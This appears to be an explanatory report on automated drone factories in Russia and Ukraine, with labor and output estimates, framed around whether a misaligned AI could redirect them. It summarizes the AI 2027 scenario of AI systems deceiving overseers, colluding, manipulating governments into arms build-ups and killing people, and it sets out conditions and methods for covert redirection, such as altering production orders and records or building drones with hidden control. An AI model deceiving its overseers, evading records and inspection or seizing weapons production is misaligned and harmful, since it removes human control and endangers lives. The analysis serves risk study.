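# Automated Drone and Munitions Factories and the Risk That an AI Redirects Them

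## Why would a weapons factory matter to a misaligned AI?

In automated weapons factories, machines and software do work on drones, missiles or shells that people once did by hand. Ukraine now builds small drones by the million, and Russia builds long-range attack drones by the tens of thousands. The United States and China are building or planning weapons plants that their promoters call highly automated or "software-defined", meaning that designs, work instructions and schedules sit in software, so a plant can switch products with little fixed tooling. Armies want these plants so they can get more weapons sooner. The plants also matter to people who study the risks of advanced AI, because an AI system that set out to act against humans would need many physical things that humans currently make.

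A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In one small case, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents created by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The break-in became a main subject of a Senate hearing, which Krishnan (2026) covered in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A break-in during a test does not show that any AI holds lasting aims against people, and people in the field disagree about how likely that is. *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, by Dugan, quotes a former Anthropic researcher who thinks it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control to AI. When the city council asked OpenAI's head of policy development to quantify the risk, she said she did not know.

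If such an AI did exist, it would still depend on physical equipment. The Hugging Face agents did all their work on computers, which need electricity from power plants that people maintain and chips that people make and replace. An AI that got rid of those people would last only until a part it could not replace wore out, unless it had become what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. It would also need hardware to use force, since a program cannot field a drone that nobody has built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told 80,000 Hours that whatever the AIs' goals are, "it helps to have physical actuators". He added that the same robots would earn money, mend roads and help in a contest with China, so companies and governments would want them built anyway.

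Kokotajlo expects the robots to come mostly from converted car factories. A weapons factory differs from a car factory in that its products can be used for force as soon as they leave the plant, and that a government that feels threatened will pay for the factory, rush it and keep it secret.

### The build-up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published version of the worry. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a model that OpenBrain's researchers suspect of deceiving them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. By December 2027, Agent-5 advises much of the American government. It could attempt an open coup, but it waits because people could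 probably still switch it off.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the factories are built in 2028. Agent-5 and the Chinese model, which is also misaligned, privately agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new drones, robots and missiles, and promises weapons to counter them. The Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives its usual rules and the AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the pay. Agent-5 directs their work in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity produces weapons and consumer goods, but most of it produces more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a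 million robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal and replace both AIs with a joint successor, which inherits the aims of both. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The new weapons do little of the killing in this scenario. The arms race matters mainly because it gives people a reason to waive rules and spend money on new industry, and that industry lets the AI manage without the people it kills. One of the possible weapons listed in the scenario is close to what factories make today. It is a version of the FPV drone (a small first-person-view craft that a pilot flies by video link, usually with an explosive on board) that needs no signal. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers of these drones and launch them at data centers and military bases.

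All of this is a scenario, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that "much of this is guesswork". They compare writing the later chapters to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that gaming things out in detail is valuable even when the particular version is unlikely. The story is best read as a worked example of how an AI could go from giving advice to controlling factories, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

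The speed of the factory conversion is the part of the scenario most open to checking. AI 2027 starts from the American conversion of car plants to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster, which it calls a reasonable guess. Kokotajlo argues for the multiplier on the grounds that the best industrialists already far outpace ordinary ones, so human performance cannot be near a ceiling. Asked in an interview how much regulation and ordinary friction would slow things down, he said "Enormously", and that this was why the process takes a whole year in the story. He also offered Ukraine as a precedent, saying it now makes several million drones a year, up from what he imagined was a few hundred at the start of the war. That increase is fair evidence of what a motivated country can do with human workers.

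According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. An American production boom within a year would have to come mostly from existing factories, or from construction methods that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also moved their dates, first later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their medians for artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Neither was ever confident of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*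 (2026) then brought those medians about a year and a half closer, after coding agents improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened them slightly again and judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Their forecasts are now conditional on nothing but technical difficulty slowing development. All these dates are for software, which has to come before the factory boom.

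The August review found one miss that bears on the factories. In the story, China's leader begins to nationalize the country's AI research in mid-2026, but this does not seem to have happened yet. The miss matters because the build-up depends on two governments both being frightened.

### What would have to be true

A weapons factory could give a misaligned AI some independence from people, in the covert case, only if five things held together:

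1. The plant needs few people. The extreme case is a dark, or lights-out, factory, which runs for a stated period with nobody on the floor.
2. The AI can change the plant's orders. In a modern plant that would probably mean getting into the manufacturing execution system, the software that turns orders into jobs on the floor and records what the plant made and from which parts.
3. The change escapes the plant's own records and inspections, including the acceptance test that each item or batch must pass before the buyer takes ownership.
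4. The change escapes outside observers, who work from satellite images, wreckage, job advertisements and trade data (open-source intelligence, in the jargon).
5. The output stays useful without continued human supply. A drone with no fresh batteries, spare parts or explosives is a short-lived asset.

The five conditions are probably not independent, because meeting one makes others more likely to hold. An AI that had broken into the software that issues orders might well be able to edit the record of those orders too, and a plant with fewer workers has fewer witnesses. Simply multiplying the probabilities of the conditions therefore understates the risk. For illustration, multiplying would give about a 33 percent chance that all five hold if each had an 80 percent chance, and about a 3 percent chance if each had a 50 percent chance.

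These conditions have to hold when the AI turns on people, not when the plant opens. In *AI 2027*, the first condition is far from met at the outset, because the zones are full of human workers. The last isn't met either, since *AI 2027* accepts in an appendix that the robot economy would at first depend on human mines. The story still works because the AI does not turn on anyone until mid-2030, by which time robots have taken over the work. Until then people can still stop the plant, which is why the AI in the story spends those years being helpful.

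### Four kinds of human labor

Whether a plant "needs few people" depends on which work one counts.

Assembly is putting the product together by soldering, wiring, gluing and filling. Visitors see this work, and it is usually what a company means when it calls a line automated. Maintenance is keeping the machines running by clearing jams, changing worn tools and working out why a robot has stopped. Supply is everything the plant buys in, from motors, chips and batteries to energetics (explosives and propellants) and electricity. Most of the labor that produces these happens elsewhere, so the plant's headcount doesn't include it. Supervision and inspection is deciding what the plant makes, checking the output and signing for it.

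The usual measure is labor intensity, the human working hours behind each unit of output, and it depends heavily on how much of the supply chain is counted. Suppose a plant employs 100 people for 160 hours a month each and ships 1,000 drones a month, or 16 hours per drone. If robots replace 70 assemblers, the figure falls below 5 hours, and the company can truthfully report a 70 percent cut. But if suppliers put another 40 hours into each drone's parts, the total falls only from 56 hours to about 45, a cut of one fifth. An AI that had to do without people would need to replace all 45 of those hours, including the suppliers' labor.

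A plant stops without assemblers, mechanics and suppliers, but it may run perfectly well without supervisors and inspectors, leaving nobody in a position to notice what it is making. Supervision is also the work that software can most easily take over, because so much of it consists of reading, scheduling and approving. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the September hearing that AI agents now act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter was talking about software agents, and factories may keep their inspectors longer. Still, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully autonomous robot factories arrive, since this requires only cognitive advances. For some years,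 a plant could have thousands of people building the product and hardly anyone making decisions or checking the work.

### Three kinds of redirection

Redirection means changing what a factory makes, how much it makes, or who it makes it for, without the knowledge of the people entitled to decide. It differs from diversion, which means removing finished weapons or materials from the supply chain where someone is supposed to count them. An AI could redirect a factory in three ways.

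The AI could have the plant make more units than anyone ordered and send the surplus elsewhere. Every surplus drone uses up a motor, a battery, a charge and machine time, and needs storage until it is picked up. The AI would have to hide all of that from purchasing, the stock count and the truck driver, so this method depends most heavily on weak records. It also usually requires diverting the extra units once they are made.

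A misaligned AI could have the plant make altered units. The unit count would be correct and no material would be missing, but the units would have a hidden function, such as control software that also takes orders from a second party. They would still have to pass the buyer's acceptance test, which is harder if the buyer examines the software closely and not only flight performance. The hidden function could also be part of the design, so that a plant would introduce it by building the drone exactly as specified. In their appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if secretly loyal AIs design and pilot an army of drones, the drones share that loyalty.

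Alternatively, the AI could persuade officials to order the weapons openly by giving them a false justification. Officials with full authority would request the drones, pay for them and check the deliveries, and the records would be accurate. This still counts as redirection because the officials don't know whom the weapons will serve. The AI would need to hide only its motive. Of the five conditions, the two about escaping notice would no longer apply, and the AI could change the plant's orders through persuasion. A satellite photograph of one of the zones in *AI 2027* would only confirm what the government had announced.

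An AI that wanted weapons factories might not find it hard to persuade a government to build them. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warning in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Johnson was talking about regulation, not arms, but the AI could appeal to the same fear of losing to China, which people already sincerely hold. Still, governments do not grant every request for weapons. Budget offices, rival services and intelligence agencies with their own view of the enemy raise objections. An auditor at the plant could not help them test the AI's claims about the enemy. In *AI 2027*, interpreting intelligence on China is one of the services that Agent-5 could offer the military.

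## How many people does it take to build Russia's Shahed-type drones?

Thousands of people build Russia's Shahed-type drones, though no outsider has a reliable count. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed long-range one-way attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2. The main plant is in Alabuga, a special economic zone near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine. It has grown from two half-built halls into what its director calls the largest drone factory in the world. An AI that took control of the plant's orders today would still need its workers to build every drone.

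### From Iranian kits to local production

Russia and Iran signed a $1.7 billion deal for the drones in 2022, according to *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, an Associated Press report on ABC News. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, date the contract to early 2023 and put it at $1.75 billion. They describe it as a franchise under which the manufacturer, JSC Alabuga, would deliver 6,000 drones to the Russian army by September 2025. Iran's part included advisers, training, production equipment and a first supply of components, according to *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

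The contract moved the work to Russia in stages. Iran first sent 600 disassembled drones for Alabuga to assemble. Alabuga would then make the airframes for 1,332 more, and would also use locally made engines for the last 4,068 (FDD's Long War Journal, *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate*, 2023).

Production started slowly but then ran ahead of the contract. The War Zone's *Our First Look Inside Russia’s Shahed-136 Attack Drone Factory* quotes an assessment that by August 2023 the plant had only reassembled Iranian drones and made bodies for perhaps 300 of its own. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* reports that by April 2024 the plant could probably make airframes and most components itself, and was building almost 20 drones per working day, twice the contract rate. Albright and colleagues estimate that it delivered the 6,000th drone around the end of August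 2024, a year early.

### Handwork and machine work

People seem to do most of the airframe work and final assembly by hand. Machines probably do more of the circuit board and carbon fiber work, but published accounts describe the plant's workers in far more detail than its equipment.

The airframe is a shell of composite material. Faragasso and Albright (2024) draw on leaked company documents and recruitment posts in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone*. The posts list the tasks as gluing, cutting, drying, painting, assembling and quality control. Faragasso and Albright call the process labor-intensive but say inexperienced people can quickly learn many of the steps on the job. Under a leaked schedule, at least 100 students and 10 staff were to spend two months in Iran in spring 2023 learning to make the airframe.

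The carbon fiber comes from Alabuga-Volokno, a chemical-fiber plant that the state nuclear corporation Rosatom owns in the same zone. Charter97's *Раскрыты секретные планы Кремля до 2035 года* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico investigation, reports that the fiber strengthens the wing and internal parts such as the mounts for the engine and fuel tank.

It is less clear where the people who make the engines work. Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025) describes a national network of drone centers, in which Perm develops engines and Tomsk makes electrical components. CSIS thinks engines and guidance systems may also be made in buildings around Alabuga's assembly halls.

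The electronics come partly from Alabuga and partly from abroad. The Institute for Science and International Security, the think tank that Albright founded, has identified a building where Alabuga probably makes printed circuit boards and assembles electronic modules. Iran supplied instructions and an equipment list. Factories normally use machines to place components on circuit boards, though workers may still assemble the modules by hand. Many of the key chips still came from Western suppliers.

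Other Russian firms make at least some of the warheads and anti-jamming units, according to Albright and colleagues. The original Iranian design carried a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes plans to obtain many more warheads, including deadlier ones. Alabuga's workers may only have to fit the warheads to the drones. CSIS noticed an earth-covered store near the factory that may hold warheads ready for fitting.

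In July 2025, Zvezda, a television channel run by the Russian defense ministry, broadcast footage from inside the plant where these parts are assembled into drones. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Publishes Rare Footage of Tatarstan Drone Factory Employing Teens* (2025) describes production lines staffed largely by ninth-graders and college trainees. The presenter said, "Hundreds of machines and thousands of workers keep the factory running." Zvezda makes propaganda and had reason to make the plant look modern, yet it chose to show large numbers of teenagers at work.

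### Finding the workers

Alabuga's first serious obstacle was hiring. In early December 2022, a deputy director, S. S. Alekseev, wrote to the head of human resources that a lack of staff was disrupting the drone production schedule. The company needed 479 people and had hired 16. In January 2023, almost 75 percent of posts, especially leadership posts, were still vacant, and every production area had well under half the people it needed. Faragasso and Albright found these figures in the leaked documents. That source makes the figures some of the best staffing evidence available, although they describe a project that had barely begun.

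The company raised salaries and turned to two groups of young people. The first was students at Alabuga Polytechnic, a technical college in the zone that takes Russians from the age of 15 or 16 into a four-year program of study and work. The college had been training them for the zone's civilian firms. Students now typically attend classes in the morning and work on the production line in the afternoon, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone*. Those who drop out may have to repay the cost of their tuition, lodging and uniforms.

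The other group was foreign women aged 16 to 22, whom the company recruited through its Alabuga Start program. It didn't tell them that they might build attack drones. Applicants had to know only 100 words of Russian or English. The company offered them 60,000 rubles a month, then about $670, and assigned most of the women to the simplest airframe work. Faragasso and Albright identified 27 countries, most of them in Africa, that had sent workers by mid-2024. They estimate that more than 90 percent of the Start recruits and about a third of the Polytechnic students worked on drones.

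In its early plans, the company grouped its many beginners into modules with experienced staff. An ordinary module in the engineering and management departments had one lead specialist, two senior specialists and four student interns. In the modules for foreign recruits, the same mix of three specialists supervised eight trainees. This spread the experienced staff, who were the hardest people to find, over more beginners.

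Software that guided workers as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027* might ease this shortage by letting one specialist supervise far more trainees. The plant would still need the trainees to cut and glue the airframes.

### Plans, reports and confirmed numbers

Published headcounts for Alabuga mix people whom the company wanted with people who work there.

The 479 posts of late 2022 and the staffing scheme of early 2023 were both plans. The 2023 plan was for more than 1,100 people on each daytime shift in some periods, including design, planning and support staff as well as production workers. At least 70 percent of them were to be students and Start recruits.

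The figure of 12,000 North Korean workers also describes a plan. In November 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia intended to bring roughly that many to the zone by the end of the year, for shifts of at least 12 hours at about $2.50 an hour. CSIS mentions "reported recruits of up to 12,000" among its key findings, but it says in its fuller discussion that the nature and extent of any North Korean involvement remain unknown, and it presents no evidence that 12,000 people arrived.

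The reported figures are for people said to be at Alabuga already. Faragasso and Albright cite the Wall Street Journal's report that more than 1,000 African women had gone there by the spring of 2024. Ukrainska Pravda writes that Alabuga created 25,000 jobs in 2025 alone and that the total at the site is probably in the tens of thousands. CSIS links only about 15 percent of the zone's facilities to drones, so some of those people must work for other businesses there.

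Housing gives another rough idea of scale. CSIS counts finished buildings for about 20,000 workers, and RNZ (2025) reports an estimate that the buildings then under construction would hold up to 40,000. The workforce could be smaller than the housing capacity, because some beds may be empty or go to builders, or larger, because some employees presumably live in town.

The confirmed number is much smaller. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that investigative journalists have identified more than 2,000 employees. The journalists cannot have found everyone, so 2,000 is best treated as a minimum.

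### How many drones?

The plant made 2,738 Shahed-type drones in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, according to CNN figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024). The 2024 figure averages 640 a month. Albright and colleagues, who infer production from the number of drones Russia launches, estimate about 444 a month from January to August. The two estimates may be compatible, because launches lag behind production when an army builds up stock, and Russia launched 1,131 drones in the first 26 days of September, which their average does not cover.

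Figures for 2025 and 2026 are harder to use because many include decoys. The most common decoy is the Gerbera, a plywood-and-foam aircraft that looks like a Shahed on radar and reportedly costs a tenth as much as a Geran. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's 'largest and most secret' drone factory showcased in Kremlin-media propaganda video* gives a reported 5,200 strike drones and decoys a month as of May 2025. CSIS gives a reported figure of more than 5,500 units a month in 2026. The Moscow Times, citing Euronews, says the plant made 18,000 drones in the first half of 2025, or 3,000 a month.

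Most of that gap could be decoys. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia planned to build 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. If Alabuga's 5,500 units a month split in the same proportion, 3,000 of them would be strike drones, or 36,000 a year. That is close to the Ukrainian estimate in Charter97 that Russia can build more than 36,000 Gerans annually. The match may be partly luck, but 3,000 a month is a more sensible figure for Alabuga's strike drones than 5,500.

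The newest estimates are higher and cover the whole country. In October 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence put production at about 4,000 jet-powered drones and 2,000 conventional Geran-2s a month, according to UA.News' *Russia produces about 110 ballistic missiles each month*. Military intelligence also said that Russia had reached its target of about 10,000 drones a month, counting decoys and reconnaissance types. UNN's *Russia produces up to 3,000 jet-powered "Shaheds" every month* reports that later that month Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, estimated production at up to 3,000 jet-powered Shaheds and around 700 Geran-5s a month. The Geran-5 is also jet-powered, so his total of up to about 3,700 is close to military intelligence's 4,000.

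Euronews claimed in 2025 that Alabuga made over half of Russia's attack drones. If that is still true, the plant now builds more than 3,000 of the 6,000.

### Drones per worker

The table below divides these outputs by different counts of workers. The hours are based on each person working 160 hours a month. Many Alabuga employees work longer, but students who spend their mornings in class may work less.

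| Monthly output | Workers counted | Units per worker per month | Hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 444–640 Gerans (2024) | 1,100, the planned day shift | 0.40–0.58 | 280–400 |
| 444–640 Gerans (2024) | 2,200, if a second shift were equally large | 0.20–0.29 | 550–790 |
| 3,000 strike drones (2025–26) | 2,000 identified employees | 1.5 | 110 |
| 3,000 strike drones (2025–26) | 20,000, the capacity of finished housing | 0.15 | 1,070 |
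| 5,500 units with decoys (2026) | 2,000 identified employees | 2.75 | 60 |
| 5,500 units with decoys (2026) | 20,000, the capacity of finished housing | 0.28 | 580 |

Output in 2025–26 is therefore between 0.15 and 1.5 strike drones per worker per month. Neither end is very plausible, because 2,000 is a minimum headcount and 20,000 probably includes many people who don't build drones. If we assume that Zvezda's "thousands of workers" means 5,000 to 10,000, each worker accounts for 0.3 to 0.6 strike drones a month. That is 270 to 530 hours of labor per strike drone, including the labor that goes into decoys.

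These figures leave out many people. Alabuga has its own security service and a unit that defends the site against Ukrainian drones, and hundreds of students have trained for that unit. Construction crews are building dormitories and workshops, including about 42,000 square meters of underground workshops that The Moscow Times' *В «Алабуге» строят подземные цеха для производства дронов* (2026) describes. The plant could not operate or grow as it does without these guards and builders. Suppliers matter more, since they make the chips, warheads, carbon fiber and probably many of the engines. If all these people together were as numerous as the plant's own staff, counting them would halve the number of drones per worker.

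### What drove the growth?

Imported kits let Alabuga deliver drones before it could make them, but there were only 600 kits, and the plant's own production had overtaken them by the end of 2023. Imported parts remained important. Albright and colleagues think that purchases from China and the outsourcing of components to other Russian firms likely played a critical role in the increase in production. Outsourcing also raises Alabuga's output per worker without necessarily reducing the total labor in each drone.

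Part of the rise in the total count comes from a simpler product, the Gerbera decoy. Alabuga planned to build 10,000 Gerberas by the end of 2024, twice the number of Gerans. A plant that adds cheap decoys can multiply its output without getting better at building attack drones. The Geran does not seem to have become simpler. By mid-2025 it had gone through six modifications, and Russia now builds jet-powered versions in large numbers.

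Added labor could account for nearly all the remaining growth. Strike-drone output rose 4.7-fold, from about 640 a month in 2024 to about 3,000. If output per worker stayed the same, a workforce of 1,100 to 2,200 would have had to grow to between 5,200 and 10,300. Alabuga has finished housing for many more people than that. The starting workforce is a planned figure, so the plant may not have grown this way, but growth on this scale doesn't require a leap in automation.

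Automation may still have contributed. The Polytechnic offers courses in industrial robotics and in programming computer-controlled machine tools, but nobody outside the plant has the staffing records that would show whether it did. If only 3,000 people build the drones, output per worker has roughly doubled compared with the more generous 2024 estimates, perhaps because of practice, better equipment or both.

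The zone's recruitment abroad suggests that production still depends on human labor. At the end of October 2026 the zone signed agreements with Ghana and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on employing young people, according to UNN's *Russia recruits women from Africa to produce "Shaheds"* (2026). An analyst at the Ukrainian Center for Security and Cooperation, which investigated the program, says foreign recruits help Russia make up for a shortage of workers in its arms industry. A plant that was replacing assemblers with robots might still hire during a rapid expansion, but it would have less reason to recruit inexperienced workers from another continent.

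Materials may soon limit production as much as labor does. Albright told Politico that Russia cannot build the drone without carbon fiber, because a substitute would make it too heavy. Rosatom plans to add 500 tonnes of fiber a year at Alabuga by 2029, enough for 28,000 more airframes at about 18 kilograms each. It also wants to make the raw material for the fiber there, to rely less on imports from China. At 0.3 to 0.6 drones per worker a month, building those extra drones would take another 4,000 to 8,000 people. If the fiber arrives and output rises with far fewer new workers than that, it would be much better evidence of automation than anything published so far.

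## How does Ukraine build millions of drones, and who can keep watch over the workshops?

Ukraine builds its small drones mostly by hand, in hundreds of separate firms and workshops. Assembling an FPV drone takes one person half an hour to two hours, while each Geran from Alabuga probably takes hundreds of hours of work. Part of the difference is that the FPV figure excludes the work of making the parts, which arrive finished, many of them from China.

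### From basements to an industry

Volunteers started much of this production. Early in the full-scale war, the army could not equip its drone units properly, so public fundraising paid for many drones and people assembled them in makeshift home workshops, according to *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW. Companies followed, with 41 new aircraft makers in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. OSW attributes this growth almost entirely to drones.

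The home workshops kept operating alongside the companies. *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025) describes a visit to a basement apartment in Kyiv that produced about 100 attack drones a month. Its supervisor, a former barista, had learned the work from online classes and knew of at least 15 similar workshops in the city. He had covered the windows with paper, and satellite images would show only an apartment block.

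Ukraine built 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The defense ministry aimed to build more than 7 million in 2026 and repeated that target in April, as Wall (2026) reports in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*.

### Capacity, contracts and deliveries

Many of the largest published numbers are for capacity, which is what the firms could make if someone paid for all of it. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) quotes President Zelensky: "We make 10 million drones a year. Ten, and it will be 20." The article also describes the 10 million as manufacturing capacity, which is more likely than actual output. Arsen Zhumadilov, who heads the ministry's Defence Procurement Agency, had already put capacity at about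 10 million a year in an August 2025 interview (LB.ua's *Arsen Zhumadilov* (2025)). The state then had money for only 4 to 4.5 million, so more than half of that capacity had no government orders.

The same caution applies to a more recent figure from Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who said Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026)). He doesn't run the program, and his number is close to the capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones that the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) gives for over 160 companies.

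Ukraine says it built 2.2 million drones in 2024, but government contracts and deliveries were lower. In the first ten months, the government contracted for 1.6 million drones, and suppliers delivered about 1.28 million (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine contracts 1.8 million drones for army for next two years*, 2024). The Defense Ministry announced that it had supplied 1.2 million over the whole year (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry delivers over 1.2 million drones to defenders in 2024*), about a million fewer than Ukraine says it built. Volunteers, foreign governments and army units with their own budgets probably bought many of the rest, and some may have been in storage. The production figure could also be too high.

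For 2025 the army expected 3 million FPV drones, 2.4 million of them through the procurement agency (Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025)). In January 2026 the outgoing defense minister told parliament that the troops had received 2.2 million drones of all types in six months. Interfax-Ukraine's *Війську передано 2,2 млн дронів різного типу за останні пів року* (2026) lists 1.8 million FPV drones, 352,000 drones controlled through optical fiber, 53,000 reconnaissance drones and 23,000 long-range strike drones.

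Deliveries then grew quickly. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) covers a ministry statement about purchasing, in which deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times the earlier level. The increase was therefore about 270 percent, and it was in deliveries, not production. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) adds that FPV contracts signed so far in 2026 were 54 percent above the total for 2025. If the agency's 2025 contracts roughly matched its 2.4 million deliveries, it had ordered about 3.7 million FPV drones by early October. With other types and other buyers included, 7 million drones in 2026 looks possible. Firsov's 8 to 9 million FPV drones would need many more orders from outside the agency.

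### How to make an FPV drone

An assembler mounts four electric motors on the arms of a carbon-fiber frame, then adds the wiring and electronics. These include a camera, a radio receiver, a video transmitter and a flight controller, a small computer that adjusts the motors to keep the drone stable. Workers solder the motor wires to the circuit boards, and in the Kyiv basement, a woman who had arrived a couple of weeks earlier was already doing this.

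Then someone installs the software and tests the drone. The basement team runs each one inside a metal frame, where it can twist and flip without flying off. Soldiers at the front add the explosive charge, so drones leave workshops like this one unarmed.

At Vyrii Industries, one of the larger manufacturers, one person used to assemble four to six drones a day. The company first gave each department one step, then set up lines of nine people, where the first builds the frame, the second mounts the motors, the third installs the wiring and so on. A finished drone now comes off a line every three minutes, according to a Vyrii manager quoted in *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026). An inspector at the end checks each drone and sends faulty ones back to the assembler who made the mistake.

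Nine people each work for three minutes on a drone, which adds up to 27 minutes of labor, or 30 if the inspector is a tenth person. Under the old method, each drone took 80 to 120 minutes, assuming an eight-hour day. Output per person has risen three- or fourfold. Vyrii credits this to dividing up the work and doesn't mention robots. The manager was presenting at an industry conference where Vyrii was also recruiting, and three minutes is presumably the pace when nothing goes wrong.

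An assembler who builds 5 drones a day, 250 days a year, makes 1,250 a year. A nine-person line that kept up Vyrii's pace for eight hours a day would make 40,000. The table applies both rates to national output, as if every drone were a simple FPV.

| Drones per year | Assemblers at 5 drones a day each | Assemblers on nine-person lines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million (2025 output) | 3,200 | 900 |
| 7 million (2026 aim) | 5,600 | 1,600 |
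| 10 million (claimed capacity) | 8,000 | 2,250 |

By this estimate, a few thousand people could do the final assembly for the whole country. The real number is surely higher, because many workshops are slower than Vyrii and because heavy bombers and long-range drones take far more work. The estimate also excludes managers, testers, packers, drivers and everyone who makes the parts.

It also omits the army's own workshops. ArmyInform, the defense ministry's news agency, describes one in a marine brigade, where soldiers modify almost every new drone before it flies. They check the components, examine the firmware (the software built into the electronics), correct the settings that keep the drone stable and test it again. Serious factory defects are rare, according to the soldier in charge of firmware. The drones need changing because each unit has its own missions and radio frequencies.

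Using robots for final assembly would therefore remove only a small part of the labor behind these drones. Almost anyone can learn assembly work, so an AI that could still hire or persuade people to do it would gain little from automating it.

### The parts from China

Ukrainian drone firms at first bought almost all their parts from China. They now make many themselves, including frames, controllers and motors, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'*, but they still depend on China for components that go into those parts. Only 5 percent of the member firms of a Ukrainian arms makers' association said they used no Chinese components, while 40 percent said they used none from the United States.

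Ukraine's local production now includes drone motors. Motor-G, the country's largest maker of them, began mass production in December 2024, a year and a half after its first attempts. Machines in its factory wind copper wire around the motor cores. When the Kyiv Independent visited, output was approaching 100,000 motors a month. At four motors per drone, that is enough for nearly 300,000 drones a year, or about 7 or 8 percent of the 2025 total. The magnets still came from China, and the company's head did not expect anyone in Ukraine to start making them soon.

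Vyrii announced in 2025 that it could build a drone entirely from Ukrainian parts, including the motors and cameras. That doesn't necessarily mean the materials in those parts are Ukrainian.

Optical fiber is harder to replace. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, which makes it immune to jamming. About 90 percent of the fiber on the market is Chinese, according to OSW. The firm Hasta prints its own spools and winds the fiber onto them in a Ukrainian basement, but the fiber comes from China's Hubei province through intermediaries. OSW also lists China as a critical supplier of lithium-ion batteries, carbon fiber and integrated circuits.

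China could hurt Ukraine's drone industry badly, though perhaps not quickly. Zelensky said in May 2025 that Beijing had stopped selling drones to Ukraine, but OSW found no such halt in the customs data. Most of the goods travel through third countries such as Poland, so OSW thinks a ban aimed only at Ukraine would have a limited effect. But a Pentagon official who approves drones for military use thought China could shut down the drone industry worldwide for a year.

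Without people to run these suppliers, in China or elsewhere, an AI could keep Ukraine's assembly lines going only until the magnets, batteries and fiber ran out.

### Automated production abroad

Russia would bomb large automated plants in Ukraine, so Ukrainian firms have a strong reason not to build them there. Frontline Robotics told Kryzhanivska (2025, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*) that Russian strikes were the biggest obstacle to expanding production. Frontline has set up a joint venture with the German manufacturer Quantum Systems, which provides the industrial infrastructure while Frontline licenses the designs and organizes training. The partners plan to make more than 10,000 drones a year, all for Ukraine's forces. They chose to scale up the Linza, a small bomber, first, partly because its production suits automation.

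Ten thousand drones is about 0.25% of Ukraine's 2025 output. The venture is still only a plan, and its need to train staff suggests that people will do much of the work. But if ventures like this one grow, production would move from many hidden workshops to a few known plants, which would be easier for inspectors to visit but also easier for an intruder to redirect.

### Does dispersal protect against an AI?

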